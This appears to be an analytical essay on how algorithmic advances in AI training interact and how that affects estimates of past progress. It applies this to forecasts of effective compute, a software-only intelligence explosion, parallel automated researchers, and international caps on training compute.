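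So reinforcement learning needs a little exposure in pretraining to produce the gain, but too much exposure can make pretraining and reinforcement learning substitutes. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning made it more likely to solve such problems on the first attempt, but didn't increase the share it could solve at least once in 128 attempts, because the base model could already solve nearly all of them. On longer problems, that share rose by as much as 42 percent, provided the problems used in reinforcement learning were only slightly harder than those in pretraining.

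Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured how the effect changes across base models. They pretrained models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, in 36 combinations of the two stages. They describe the share of puzzles a model solves on its first attempt as

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

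L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the compute for reinforcement learning. C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The slope g is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in C_RL, and it rises with the amount of pretraining text (its correlation with log T is 0.84). Fourteen checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed a similar pattern.

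When the slopes are unequal, the result depends on the unit. Suppose a better algorithm makes each operation of reinforcement learning count as two. If a tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute adds 5 points for one base model and 8 for another, the algorithm adds 1.5 points to the first and 2.4 to the second, which makes it look like a complement to pretraining. But measured in reinforcement-learning compute, the gain is 2x for both models.

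The gain is also different when measured in total training compute. In Shen and colleagues' fitted law, the best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20 percent of compute for a model with 50 million parameters to 28 percent for one with 680 million. Halving the compute that reinforcement learning needs then saves 10 to 14 percent of the total, a gain of about 1.11x to 1.16x. A forecaster who multiplies a 2x advance in reinforcement learning by a 2x advance in pretraining is combining gains measured in different units.

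Shen and colleagues found the rising slope on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. On easy puzzles, the strongest models already had near-perfect scores, so their measured slopes were too low. The same training can therefore seem to complement a better base model on a hard benchmark but substitute for it on an easy one.

Longer runs bring out the bend. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve for a fixed base model and fixed training data:

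R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting reward, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which a run has made half of its eventual progress, and B sets the steepness of the curve. An advance that halves C_mid has a gain of 2x at every reward, and two such advances multiply to 4x even though their increases in reward don't add. An advance that raises B increases reward beyond the midpoint but lowers it before then. An advance that raises A has an infinite gain at rewards above the old ceiling. According to the paper, many popular changes that researchers had expected to raise the ceiling mainly affect B, so a single multiplier would describe them poorly.

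Evidence from larger language models is thinner. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared training on worked-out reasoning with ordinary instruction training at equal model size, and found that reasoning training gave clearly better results from 3 billion parameters up. Forethought considers it likely that reinforcement learning gains more at larger scale, but calls the evidence suggestive but not conclusive. It notes that reinforcement learning follows many other training stages, any of which could affect the result, and that it may be most valuable on unfamiliar tasks, for which there is no agreed measure.

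Figures for OpenAI's models come close to a direct test. Kaplan compared their pretraining losses with scores on Anthropic's version of a general capabilities index, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Better pretraining raised GPT-4.5's score 10 points above GPT-4o's, while o3, a later reasoning model with almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, scored 22 points above it. A model with GPT-4.5's pretraining and o3's reinforcement learning would complete the two-by-two comparison. If the two gains add, it would score 159, which is 32 points above GPT-4o. A higher or lower score would show that the gains interact when measured in points.

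Even a score of exactly 159 would leave the compute gain uncertain. If GPT-4.5 differed from GPT-4o only in using ten times the compute, and scores rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, o3's extra 22 points would be equivalent to using about 160 times as much compute. If GPT-4.5 used five times the compute instead, they would be equivalent to about 34 times as much.

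## Reconstructing past progress from a list of advances

Researchers estimate the total efficiency gain of the past decade in two ways. Top-down estimates come from fitting a trend to many published models. Bottom-up estimates come from listing known advances and multiplying their gains. Only the bottom-up method requires the advances to be independent, because the trend is fitted to complete models, whose performance already includes any interactions between their advances.

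### The total from a trend

The most quoted total for language models, 22,000x, comes from a trend Ho and colleagues fitted to 231 published models. They applied their estimated doubling time to the period from 2014 to 2023 and called the result a naive extrapolation. No comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000x. Observing one that large would require an early model trained with more compute than anyone had at the time.

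Small changes in the doubling time make a large difference to the total gain over nine years. The preferred estimate of 8.4 months gives a gain of about 7,400x, while a gain of 22,000x corresponds to a doubling time of about 7.5 months. The ends of the 95 percent interval, 14.3 and 4.5 months, give gains of about 190x and 17 million x.

The method assumes that the quality of a model's algorithms depends only on its date, not that advances are independent. It therefore treats a leading company and a university group that publish in the same month as having equally good algorithms. It also assumes that the gain is the same at every scale. This matters when forecasters combine the total gain with growth in compute. Ho and colleagues, for example, multiplied a 22,000x algorithmic gain by a roughly millionfold increase in physical compute to get a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute.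 They warn that this extrapolation neglects scale dependence.

Byrnes (2026) points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that a trend could therefore record the transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs as yearly progress, even if developers did nothing but build larger transformers. One commenter replied that a fit to models of many sizes could avoid this error, because it would show that later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute. This is true in principle, but in the actual data larger models and better methods arrived together, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their effects hard to separate.

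### Selection bias in the trend

Developers also choose how much compute and data to use partly because of how good their methods are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this can bias the trend in either direction. To keep the algebra simple, he assumes that model size is not a limit and that the irreducible loss is negligible. The loss then follows

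ln L = ln B − β ln D − γ(Y − Y₀) − βε

Here D is the number of training tokens and Y is the year. β measures how much extra text helps, and γ measures how quickly the loss falls each year with the same amount of text. The yearly rate of progress is γ/β. The last term, ε, is how far ahead of that year's average a developer's methods are, which researchers fitting a trend can't observe.

If developers with better methods also use more text, the estimated effect of text includes some of the effect of the methods, so β comes out too high and the rate of progress too low. This could happen because developers who are good at collecting data tend to be good at algorithms too. But a company that already leads because of better methods may see no need for a huge dataset, in which case the fit overstates progress.

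Whitfill simulated both cases, using the dataset sizes and dates of the models in Ho and colleagues' study and a true rate of 45 percent a year. The fit gave 16.5 percent when the correlation between ε and the logarithm of dataset size was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. Compounded continuously over nine years, the true rate gives a gain of 57x, while the two estimates give about 4x and 4,300x. The size of the error depends on how much the simulated developers differ from one another, which Whitfill had to assume.

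Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues' trend overstates the rate of progress. Controlled experiments, which hold the algorithm fixed, give a β of about 0.37, while the trend gives about 0.04. If γ is unchanged, the trend would overstate the rate by a factor of about nine. Anson Ho, the trend study's first author, wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that this was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

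Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate, and it is almost certainly too large for the total. Dividing the rate of progress by nine would turn a 22,000x gain into about 3x. But the switch from LSTMs to modern transformers, which happened in the same period, gave 7.9x in Gundlach and colleagues' controlled experiment, even at a very small scale. Part of the difference in β is probably harmless. Ho and colleagues' preferred formula omits irreducible loss, which lowers β and γ together, so their ratio hardly changes. They report that the omission doesn't change their estimated doubling times in practice.

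### The total from a list

Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers themselves assign the algorithms and compute. Researchers can use such experiments in a bottom-up estimate, but they also have to find every important advance and combine the gains correctly.

At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100x. The advances they tested gave less than 10x, and they estimated from other papers that the remaining ones also gave less than 10x. Multiplying these two bounds gives the 100x limit. Multiplying only the gains with specific figures, which are the measured 7.9x, 2x for mixture-of-experts and 1.68x for better tokenizers, gives about 27x.

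At the amount of compute that notable models used in 2023, the November 2026 revision of their paper gives about 3,360x:

| Step | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan's split | 352x | Extrapolated scaling laws |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | Calculation from the Chinchilla formula |
| Newer transformer components and mixture-of-experts | 2.6x | Removal tests, a joint test and published estimates |

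Little of this total depends on the advances being independent. Gundlach and colleagues never trained a transformer with Kaplan's split, so they derived the 352x by taking the gain from an LSTM to their Retro transformer, which has the older components, and dividing it by the 3.7x they had calculated for Chinchilla's split. The first two steps therefore form a sequence, and the 3.7x cancels when they are multiplied. The fitted curves for the LSTM and the Retro transformer directly give a gain of about 1,300x for a transformer trained with 10^22 FLOPs, which matches the product of the two steps.

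The top-down and bottom-up estimates differ more on the transformer's share of the gain than on the total. In the table, the switch to a transformer makes up 72 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, compared with about 20 percent in Ho and colleagues' analysis. Their formula gives the transformer nearly the same compute gain at every scale, so any advantage that grows with compute has to appear elsewhere, most likely in the yearly trend.

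The trend estimate of 22,000x is about 6.5 times the bottom-up total of 3,360x. Better data, better tokenizers and many small advances could all contribute to this gap, but its size also depends on which years the totals cover. Gundlach and colleagues treat the 22,000x as covering 2012 to 2023, whereas Ho and colleagues calculated it from 2014. A doubling time of 8.4 months gives 7,400x over nine years and 54,000x over eleven, which would make the gap 2.2x or 16x. The trend estimate's interval runs from 190x to 17 million x, so the bottom-up total falls within it and doesn't contradict the trend.

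Earlier versions of the paper gave other totals. The first gave 6,930x by 2023, with a gap of about 3.2x, and Gundlach and colleagues still state this total in the abstract of their 2026 conference paper. Advances whose gains don't change with scale contribute about 2.6x in both the first and current versions. The scale-dependent part, which is extrapolated, fell from 2,700x to about 1,300x, and this change alone halved the total.

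The first version also gave a figure of 21,400x for progress up to 2025. This nearly equals 22,000x, but it covers a later end date and more compute. Epoch AI's newsletter quotes a gain of over 20,000x from the paper, along with the old yearly rate of 2.23x. Byrnes wrote that the paper claimed to account perfectly for the top-down total. A gain of 3,360x over eleven years is about 2.1x per year.

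### Shrinking the separate gains

Before stacking the gains, Gundlach and colleagues corrected the five that they had measured by removing one component at a time. Those gains multiply to 3.55x, but the components together gave only 1.33x. They therefore shrank every gain by the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, which amounts to raising each one to the power

log 1.33 / log 3.55 ≈ 0.225

The gain from moving normalization to the start of each layer, for example, falls from 1.87x to 1.15x, and the gain from rotary encoding falls from 1.44x to 1.09x. The five corrected gains multiply to 1.33x.

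This correction is right for the total at the scale of the experiment, because it replaces the product of the individual gains with a measurement. The corrected gains of the individual components are much less certain. Shrinking them all in proportion assumes that each component contributed to the interaction in proportion to the size of its gain. If the placement of normalization caused the whole interaction, only its gain should shrink.

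The correction changes the gap considerably. Without it, the total would be about 9,000x and the gap 2.4x. Gundlach and colleagues found a joint gain of 2.7x when they compared individual training curves instead of scaling fits, and using that figure would give a total of about 6,800x.

The correction is harder to justify at other scales. Gundlach and colleagues measured the joint gain at a loss that a transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOPs, and applied it to runs with millions of times as much compute. The scaling curves for the Retro and modern transformers are nearly parallel in models with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, which supports this extrapolation. But if the small difference in slope persists, it would raise the total to about 6,000x. Post-norm might also make a large, deep Retro transformer unstable, so that it does much worse than its curve predicts. Training one large Retro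 transformer and one large modern one would test the extrapolation without measuring the components separately.

The 2x factor for mixture-of-experts was not corrected this way, because it comes from other researchers' comparisons and was not part of the joint test. Only here does the 3,360x total still rely on multiplying separately measured gains. The 2x may also be too low at large scale. Using the 7x that Tian and colleagues predicted for 10^22 FLOPs would raise the total to almost 12,000x, although they studied newer designs than developers had before 2023.

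A list can also be incomplete. One commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six of the more than 40 innovations the field had produced. The commenter's examples included the Muon optimizer and the reinforcement-learning methods behind DeepSeek-R1. One of the paper's authors replied that these were important but fell outside the period the paper covers, which ends in mid-2023. The objection therefore has little bearing on the 3,360x figure, but it is a good reason not to extend the same list to 2026.

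### Counting the same gain twice

The total can be wrong even when every listed gain is accurate and all the advances are independent. Byrnes argues that developers' estimates of algorithmic progress may include some gains that forecasters also count as growth in compute.

The main example is utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. A company runs its chips at 60 percent. When it buys more, moving data between them slows the larger cluster down, and utilization drops to 40 percent. Engineers then rewrite the software and bring utilization back to 60 percent. They may reasonably record this as a 1.5x improvement.

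Suppose the company doubled its number of chips. Utilization is the same as at the start, so the company now carries out twice as many useful operations. A forecaster who multiplies 2x for the chips by 1.5x for the software gets 3x, which is too high because it omits the earlier drop in utilization, a factor of 0.67. Multiplying all three factors gives 2x.

This error differs from dependence between advances, and no experiment that combines advances would reveal it. It arises when a forecaster multiplies growth in operations by improvements that developers measured in dollars or hours. Using one unit throughout avoids it. A forecaster who measures compute in operations actually carried out has already counted the full 2x from utilization, so utilization has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.

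New chips create a similar problem. If a chip handles low-precision numbers faster, engineers may have to adapt the training method to use that speed. Byrnes imagines that this cuts the price by 1.3x, a gain that could be counted twice, as better hardware and as a better algorithm.

Published figures support the idea that much software work only keeps utilization from falling. One commenter listed utilization of 30 percent for a single chip in 2019, 46 percent for Google's PaLM in 2022, and 39 percent for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025, on a cluster of 32,000 chips. Byrnes had originally allowed up to 20x for such optimizations and rewrote that part of the essay in response to the comment.

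Byrnes's larger claim, that double counting explains much of Dario Amodei's estimate of 4x a year, is more speculative. Byrnes takes the estimate to imply at least 3,000x over seven years, partly by multiplying Amodei's examples, since three advances of 10x make 1,000x. That step assumes that the examples' gains multiply. A commenter pointed out that Amodei gave 4x as the current rate, not as the average since 2018. Without a list of the gains behind the 4x, outsiders can't tell how many of them are also counted in figures for compute or hardware.

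### From GPT-2 to nanochat

Byrnes checked this view of progress against the falling cost of matching GPT-2. According to Karpathy, OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours in 2019, at about $8 an hour each, or roughly $43,000. In early 2026, nanochat matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. Byrnes splits the difference of about 600x as follows:

| Source of savings | Factor |
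|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x |
| Software optimizations | 2.5x |
| Better data | 8x |

Only the first factor is based on a separate estimate, Epoch AI's figure of 30 percent annual growth in the operations a dollar buys. The other three had to multiply to 100x, and Byrnes prefaced the split with "it might be something like". The split shows that a modest role for algorithms is compatible with a 600x fall in cost, but 10x for algorithms and 4x for data would fit equally well.

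*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* splits an earlier part of the same fall differently. In 2024, Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 model for $672. The essay attributes about 10x of the saving to hardware and 3x to using fewer operations, which leaves roughly 2.25x for better utilization and other software gains. These factors have a firmer basis, because the cost of a run is, by definition,

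cost = operations / (utilization × peak operations per dollar)

Savings in these three quantities multiply exactly, even when advances interact. Data and algorithms both affect the number of operations, so independence matters when we split that factor between them.

The same formula gives a rough check on Byrnes's numbers. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and Karpathy says it trained on about 100 billion tokens, or ten passes over its text. That makes 9 × 10^20 operations. The nanochat run took three hours on eight H100 chips, each with a peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second. At 40 to 50 percent utilization, it used about 4 × 10^19 operations. GPT-2 used 21 to 26 times as many, which is less than the 40x obtained by multiplying Byrnes's factors for algorithms and data.

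Nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain how many passes GPT-2 made over its training data, and published guesses include 12, 20 and 100. With 20 passes, the saving in operations would be 42x to 52x, close to Byrnes's 40x. The other essay assumes ten passes, partly because 20 would leave an implausibly small factor for software. Both splits therefore contain at least one number that its author chose with the result in mind, and neither measures how much of the saving came from data.

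### How much of the progress is data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that better data accounts for most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. One of his examples is Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to larger training sets that match the tested skills much more closely. He also cites spending on data, noting that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-made training data, each had revenue of around a billion dollars a year.

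Anson Ho largely accepts this in Epoch AI's newsletter. He guesses that software progress, including post-training, runs at about 10x a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x. At 10x, the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would bring a millionfold gain, which he finds hard to attribute to changes in architecture. He thinks scale-dependent advances also played a large part, but he is not convinced that either explanation accounts for a gain that large. In the year before he wrote, capabilities kept improving without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

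Some gains from data depend partly on which compute researchers count. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher, and researchers usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher. By that count, DistilBERT's gain was more than 30x, because it kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. A developer who doesn't already have a teacher can't get the same result with so little compute.

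The case for data also depends on how performance is measured. Ho and colleagues used perplexity on Wikipedia and newspaper text, where data aimed at mathematics or coding benchmarks should help much less. Data gains measured on benchmarks therefore can't simply fill the gap in the historical total. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) found a 12.0x gain for data sets from 2019 to 2025, which would more than close the 6.5x gap, but that gain applies to a different measure and partly to different years.

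That experiment is close to one Millidge proposed, in which researchers train old and new recipes on old and new data. The gain was 12.0x for data, 3.7x for recipes and 15x for both together. Since the separate gains multiply to 44x rather than 15x, the share of credit each receives depends on the order in which they are counted. If the published gains are those of each improvement alone, data accounts for 92 percent of the joint gain on a logarithmic scale when counted first and 52 percent when counted second. If they come from removal tests, these shares are reversed. Averaging over both orders gives data 72 percent. Data therefore gets at least half the credit in this experiment, but measurement cannot determine which figure between 52 and 92 percent to use.

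The experimenters caution that data quality may matter less in larger models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also think many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible. A compute multiplier measured in small runs does not include that benefit.

The boundary between the two categories is also unclear. GPT-2 trained on the same text many times, while Karpathy's replication trained on a larger collection once. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* counts much of the saving as better use of data and puts the gain from quality alone, at a fixed amount of text, at around 2x to 4x. Someone else could reasonably count all of it as data. Commenters on Byrnes's essay raised similar cases. Nanochat trains on educational web text that an algorithm filtered, and the tasks that developers write for reinforcement learning would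 be useless without the training method. If neither the tasks nor the method gives any gain alone, whichever is added last gets all of the credit.

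## What dependence between advances does to forecasts

Forecasters use compute-equivalent gains in three ways, and dependence affects each of them differently.

The most common way to forecast is to extend a measured yearly rate of progress. That rate already includes the effects of any dependence between past advances. The forecast will be wrong if future advances combine better or worse than past ones did, or if compute grows at a different pace.

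A forecaster can instead list the advances that developers might make and multiply their gains. Any dependence between the advances then becomes an error in the forecast. The forecaster can't correct it by measuring the combined gain, because nobody has yet trained a model that contains all of them.

Other forecasts are about progress while training compute stays fixed, perhaps because chips run short or a treaty caps training runs. The main danger in these forecasts is that algorithmic advances can depend on compute. Past rates of progress come from years when compute grew several-fold annually, and some of that progress may have needed the growth.

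### Ten advances of 1.5x

Suppose a forecaster expects ten advances of 1.5x each. The total depends heavily on how much of the log gain developers realise when they combine them:

| Share of log gain realised | Total gain | Average gain per advance |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (substitutes) | 17x | 1.33x |
| 100% (independent) | 58x | 1.50x |
| 120% (complements) | 130x | 1.63x |

The highest total is almost eight times the lowest, although the average gain per advance changes only from 1.33x to 1.63x. At a share of 70 percent, developers would need about 14 such advances to reach 58x.

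The share from one experiment can't be applied to every list of advances, because its meaning depends on how the individual gains were measured. Gundlach and colleagues' joint log gain was only 22 percent of what their removal tests implied, which points to complements. A forecaster who applied 22 percent to ten gains measured by adding each advance to an old baseline would predict a total of 2.5x, but if the advances were complements, the total would be more than 58x.

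The share of the log gain realised also changes with the number of advances. Suppose any two of the 1.5x advances realise 95 percent of their log gain, so that a pair gives 2.16x instead of 2.25x, and only pairs interact. Ten advances form 45 pairs, whose interactions remove 45 percent of the log gain and leave 9.3x. Twenty advances would leave 1.5x, the same as a single advance. Real advances presumably stop interfering with each other long before that, but the share measured on two or three advances is a poor guide to the share for ten.

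Developers drop changes that don't help on top of their current system, so the advances in a released model probably combine better than those in a list of promising papers would.

### Current estimates of the yearly rate

A measured rate avoids the problem of combining gains, but the estimates disagree widely. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI collected several, including one by Aaron Scher and one by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker. They give the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year:

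| Estimate | Coverage | Central rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pretraining | 3x | 2x to 40x (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining | 6x | 2x to 50x (95%) |
| Scher's overall judgement | Mostly pretraining | 20x | 2x to 200x (80%) |
| Anson Ho's overall judgement | All training | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

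The intervals are wide partly because there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that would be a fivefold gain in a month, which would compound to 244-million-fold in a year. Ho treats such results as outliers. He finds a more believable gain of 2x to 5x a year by comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later model that took about the same compute to train and scores far higher on MMLU.

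Over three years, the ends of Ho's interval compound to 8x and 125,000x. That range is far wider than the gap between 17x and 130x in the example of ten advances. Uncertainty about the rate is therefore a bigger problem for extrapolating a trend than uncertainty about how advances combine.

No single rate describes every developer, either. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a 7.5x efficiency gain to algorithmic improvements shared among developers, over a period when frontier compute grew almost 5,000-fold. Developers differed by as much as 61x in the compute they needed for the same capability. At 3x a year, that gap equals almost four years of progress.

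### Rates inside effective compute

Many forecasts multiply the rate of algorithmic progress by the growth rate of compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5x from better hardware, 2.5x from rising investment and 3x from better algorithms. The product is 11.25x, which the paper rounds down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute.

Multiplying the growth rates of spending and operations per dollar is safe, because compute is the product of the two quantities. Including the algorithmic rate assumes that algorithms would improve by 3x a year regardless of what happened to compute. If half of that gain, on a log scale, instead depends on growing compute, effective compute would grow by only 1.7x a year (the square root of 3) when spending and hardware stood still.

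Differences between published rates also compound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models has grown about 5x a year, and five years at that rate would multiply it by roughly 3,000 by 2030. The report estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves 2x to 6x a year. Multiplying the two over those five years gives 100,000 to 24 million times as much effective compute.

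*GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, lets software efficiency S respond to research spending I:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

θ sets the overall productivity of research, and λ sets how strongly progress responds to spending. If φ is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder. If it is negative, improvements make later ones easier. A user can therefore represent advances that mostly obstruct or mostly help one another, but only as an average. The size of the training run doesn't appear in the equation, so S can keep growing at fixed training compute as long as research spending continues.

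Effective compute ignores differences between scales, and it also has another limit, which *GATE* acknowledges. A single number can't distinguish an advance that only reduces the compute needed for existing abilities from one that saves little compute but lets models do tasks that none could do before. *GATE* may therefore place important thresholds in automation too early or too late.

### Progress without more chips

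The dispute over a software-only intelligence explosion depends on what happens at fixed compute. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research and improve AI software. Better software makes those systems more capable or lets more of them run, so they improve the software even faster, without additional chips.

Economists summarise the question with a returns parameter, r. It is the number of times that software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Under steady growth,

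r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each round is more than enough to produce the next, and it slows down if r is below 1.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that efficiency grows by 0.92 log points a year, or 2.5x, and research effort by 0.86, or 2.4x. The ratio of these log growth rates, r, is about 1.07. For an intelligence explosion in his model, AI must also become able to do new research tasks quickly enough, but this second condition is easier to meet. Both conditions held in 49 percent of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability because the inputs are so uncertain. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

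Those who doubt an explosion argue that past algorithmic gains needed growing compute. In an August 2026 essay for Forethought, James Tillman uses figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, which found that algorithms improved by 21,400x along the historical path of rising compute, but by only 155x with compute held at 10^18 FLOPs. On a logarithmic scale, the second gain is half the first.

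Tillman counts from 2017 to 2025 and gets doubling times of about 7 months for the larger total and 13 months at fixed compute. Gundlach and colleagues gave a yearly rate of 2.23x for the larger total, which implies a start around 2012 and doubling times of about 10 and 20 months. With either start date, progress at fixed compute is about half as fast. Even the fixed-compute rate may be too high as a forecast, because almost all of the 155x gain comes from replacing LSTMs with transformers, which developers can't do again.

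Tadepalli lists central estimates of r from five studies and data sets, including his own, that run from 0.83 to 1.89. Halving the rate would bring all five below 1, although the upper ends of some intervals would stay above it. Tom Davidson, who generally expects an intelligence explosion to be possible, writes in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that dependence on training compute could halve r and "very plausibly block" an explosion. This concession applies less clearly to Tadepalli's own estimate, which relies mainly on the fall in compute needed to run models, not to train them.

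*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example of such a block. Let A be the quality of algorithms, T the training compute and C the resulting capability, with

C = min(A, T) × T

With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further to 200 adds nothing until compute grows. Automated researchers could then keep making discoveries that nobody had enough compute to use.

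The other side answers that new advances may open up further ones. Tillman suggests thinking of a separate pool of possible improvements at each scale of compute. Developers gain access to a pool when they can afford runs of that size, and they explore it gradually. We could then infer little from past progress about pools that nobody has reached. If an explosion began when training runs used 10^32 FLOPs, it might produce many algorithms that offer no benefit at 10^27. He compares this to the human brain, which is largely a scaled-up primate brain but can do much that no other primate's can.

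So the same evidence can lower or raise a forecast. It lowers the estimate of past progress at fixed compute, but it also weakens the case for expecting the future to resemble the past. The first effect is better supported, because the slower past rate comes from measurements, though heavily extrapolated ones, while the richness of the unexplored pools is a conjecture. Greater uncertainty by itself only widens the range of possible values of r, which makes an explosion more likely if the central estimate is below 1 and less likely if it is above 1.

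Many analyses assume that software improves by 3x a year. Ho estimates 10x, which would roughly double r for the same growth in research effort. But those analyses also credit researchers with gains that came from scaling up compute, and correcting for that would lower r. On balance, Ho now thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, though he doesn't rule it out. He asks why developers haven't already found large gains at fixed compute if such gains are easy to find.

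A calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows how closely balanced these corrections are. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Assuming 3x a year for both algorithmic progress and growth in research effort, it finds that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. The paper estimates the actual figure at about 9 percent, based on a speedup that Anthropic's staff reported and that the paper treats as too high. With algorithmic progress of 10x a year, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and 9 percent would be enough. If half of that 10x (on a log scale) disappeared at fixed compute, about 3.2x a year would remain and the threshold would return to about 15 percent.

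Limited compute could also hold back research, regardless of how advances combine. Researchers need chips for experiments, and adding researchers can't fully make up for a shortage of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a standard economic formula for this tradeoff. With one common parameter setting, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by only about 30x.

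### Automated researchers who test changes separately

A company with thousands of automated researchers could have each one test a change against the same baseline, then merge everything that helped. If the changes depended on each other, merging them would help less than expected from the separate results.

If the changes are substitutes, each passes its own test, but the merged system gains less than the product of the individual gains. Suppose a hundred agents each find a 1 percent gain, for a product of 2.7x. If the changes relieve only ten bottlenecks, with ten perfect substitutes for each, the merged system gains only 1.1x.

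Complements create the opposite problem. Two changes that work only together each fail when tested alone, so the agents discard both. A hundred candidate changes form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so testing every combination would quickly use up the compute available from a fixed stock of chips. Fractional factorial designs would save compute only by ignoring some interactions.

Complements can also make progress uneven. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each take half of the compute, and AI research agents are good at improving only one. Cutting that part's compute tenfold gives a total gain of 1.8x. Progress then stalls, because Amdahl's law keeps the total below 2x however much further that part improves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". If the agents later learn to cut the other part's compute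 tenfold, that step gives a further 5.5x. A forecaster who extrapolated only from the stall would badly underestimate that gain.

Agents could avoid misleading combinations by working in sequence, each building on the latest system, but they would then have to wait for one another and lose much of the advantage of having thousands of agents. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that models of technological progress have neglected the ability to divide, coordinate and recombine work. Unlike a second factory, which can double output by repeating the first one's work, a second research team adds almost nothing if it makes the same discovery as the first. Substitutes are a milder case, in which the discoveries differ but their benefits overlap.

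Tadepalli's model has one parameter for duplicated effort among researchers working at the same time and another for ideas getting harder to find. Advances that substitute for each other would act like duplicated effort if agents discover them in parallel, and would make later research look harder if agents discover them one after another. Historical data on human researchers include both effects, but only at the scale of human teams, and the work of thousands of similar agents might overlap much more.

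The NanoGPT speedrun offers a little evidence. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an agent's gains roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, whereas human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1 percent gain. The agent may have run out of ideas, or its later ideas may have overlapped with earlier ones, and the spending curve isn't enough to tell which.

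### Limits on training compute

Some proposals for restraining AI would cap the size of training runs. How long a cap stays effective depends on how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a dangerous capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOPs and monitor those above 10^22. It assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and largely for this reason it would also restrict research on AI algorithms.

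For a capability that takes 10^26 FLOPs today, the assumed rate determines how soon a run below the cap could reach it:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10^24 FLOPs is enough |
|---|---|
| 1.5x | 11.4 |
| 1.7x | 8.4 |
| 3x | 4.2 |
| 10x | 2.0 |
| 60x | 1.1 |

Dependence between advances can also determine whether the capability fits under the cap. Ten independent advances of 1.5x each would reduce the compute required by 58x, which is not enough. If the advances were complements and together gave 130x, the requirement would fall below the cap.

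*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites rates of algorithmic progress from 3x to 60x a year and says this progress would weaken a cap because governments would have to keep lowering the limit for monitored data centers, and dangerous training would eventually become possible on clusters too small to monitor. Scher and colleagues would allow up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. At 40 percent utilization, those chips could perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year. If efficiency improved at 3x a year, it would rise fivefold in about a year and a half, enough for those chips to match a run at today's cap.

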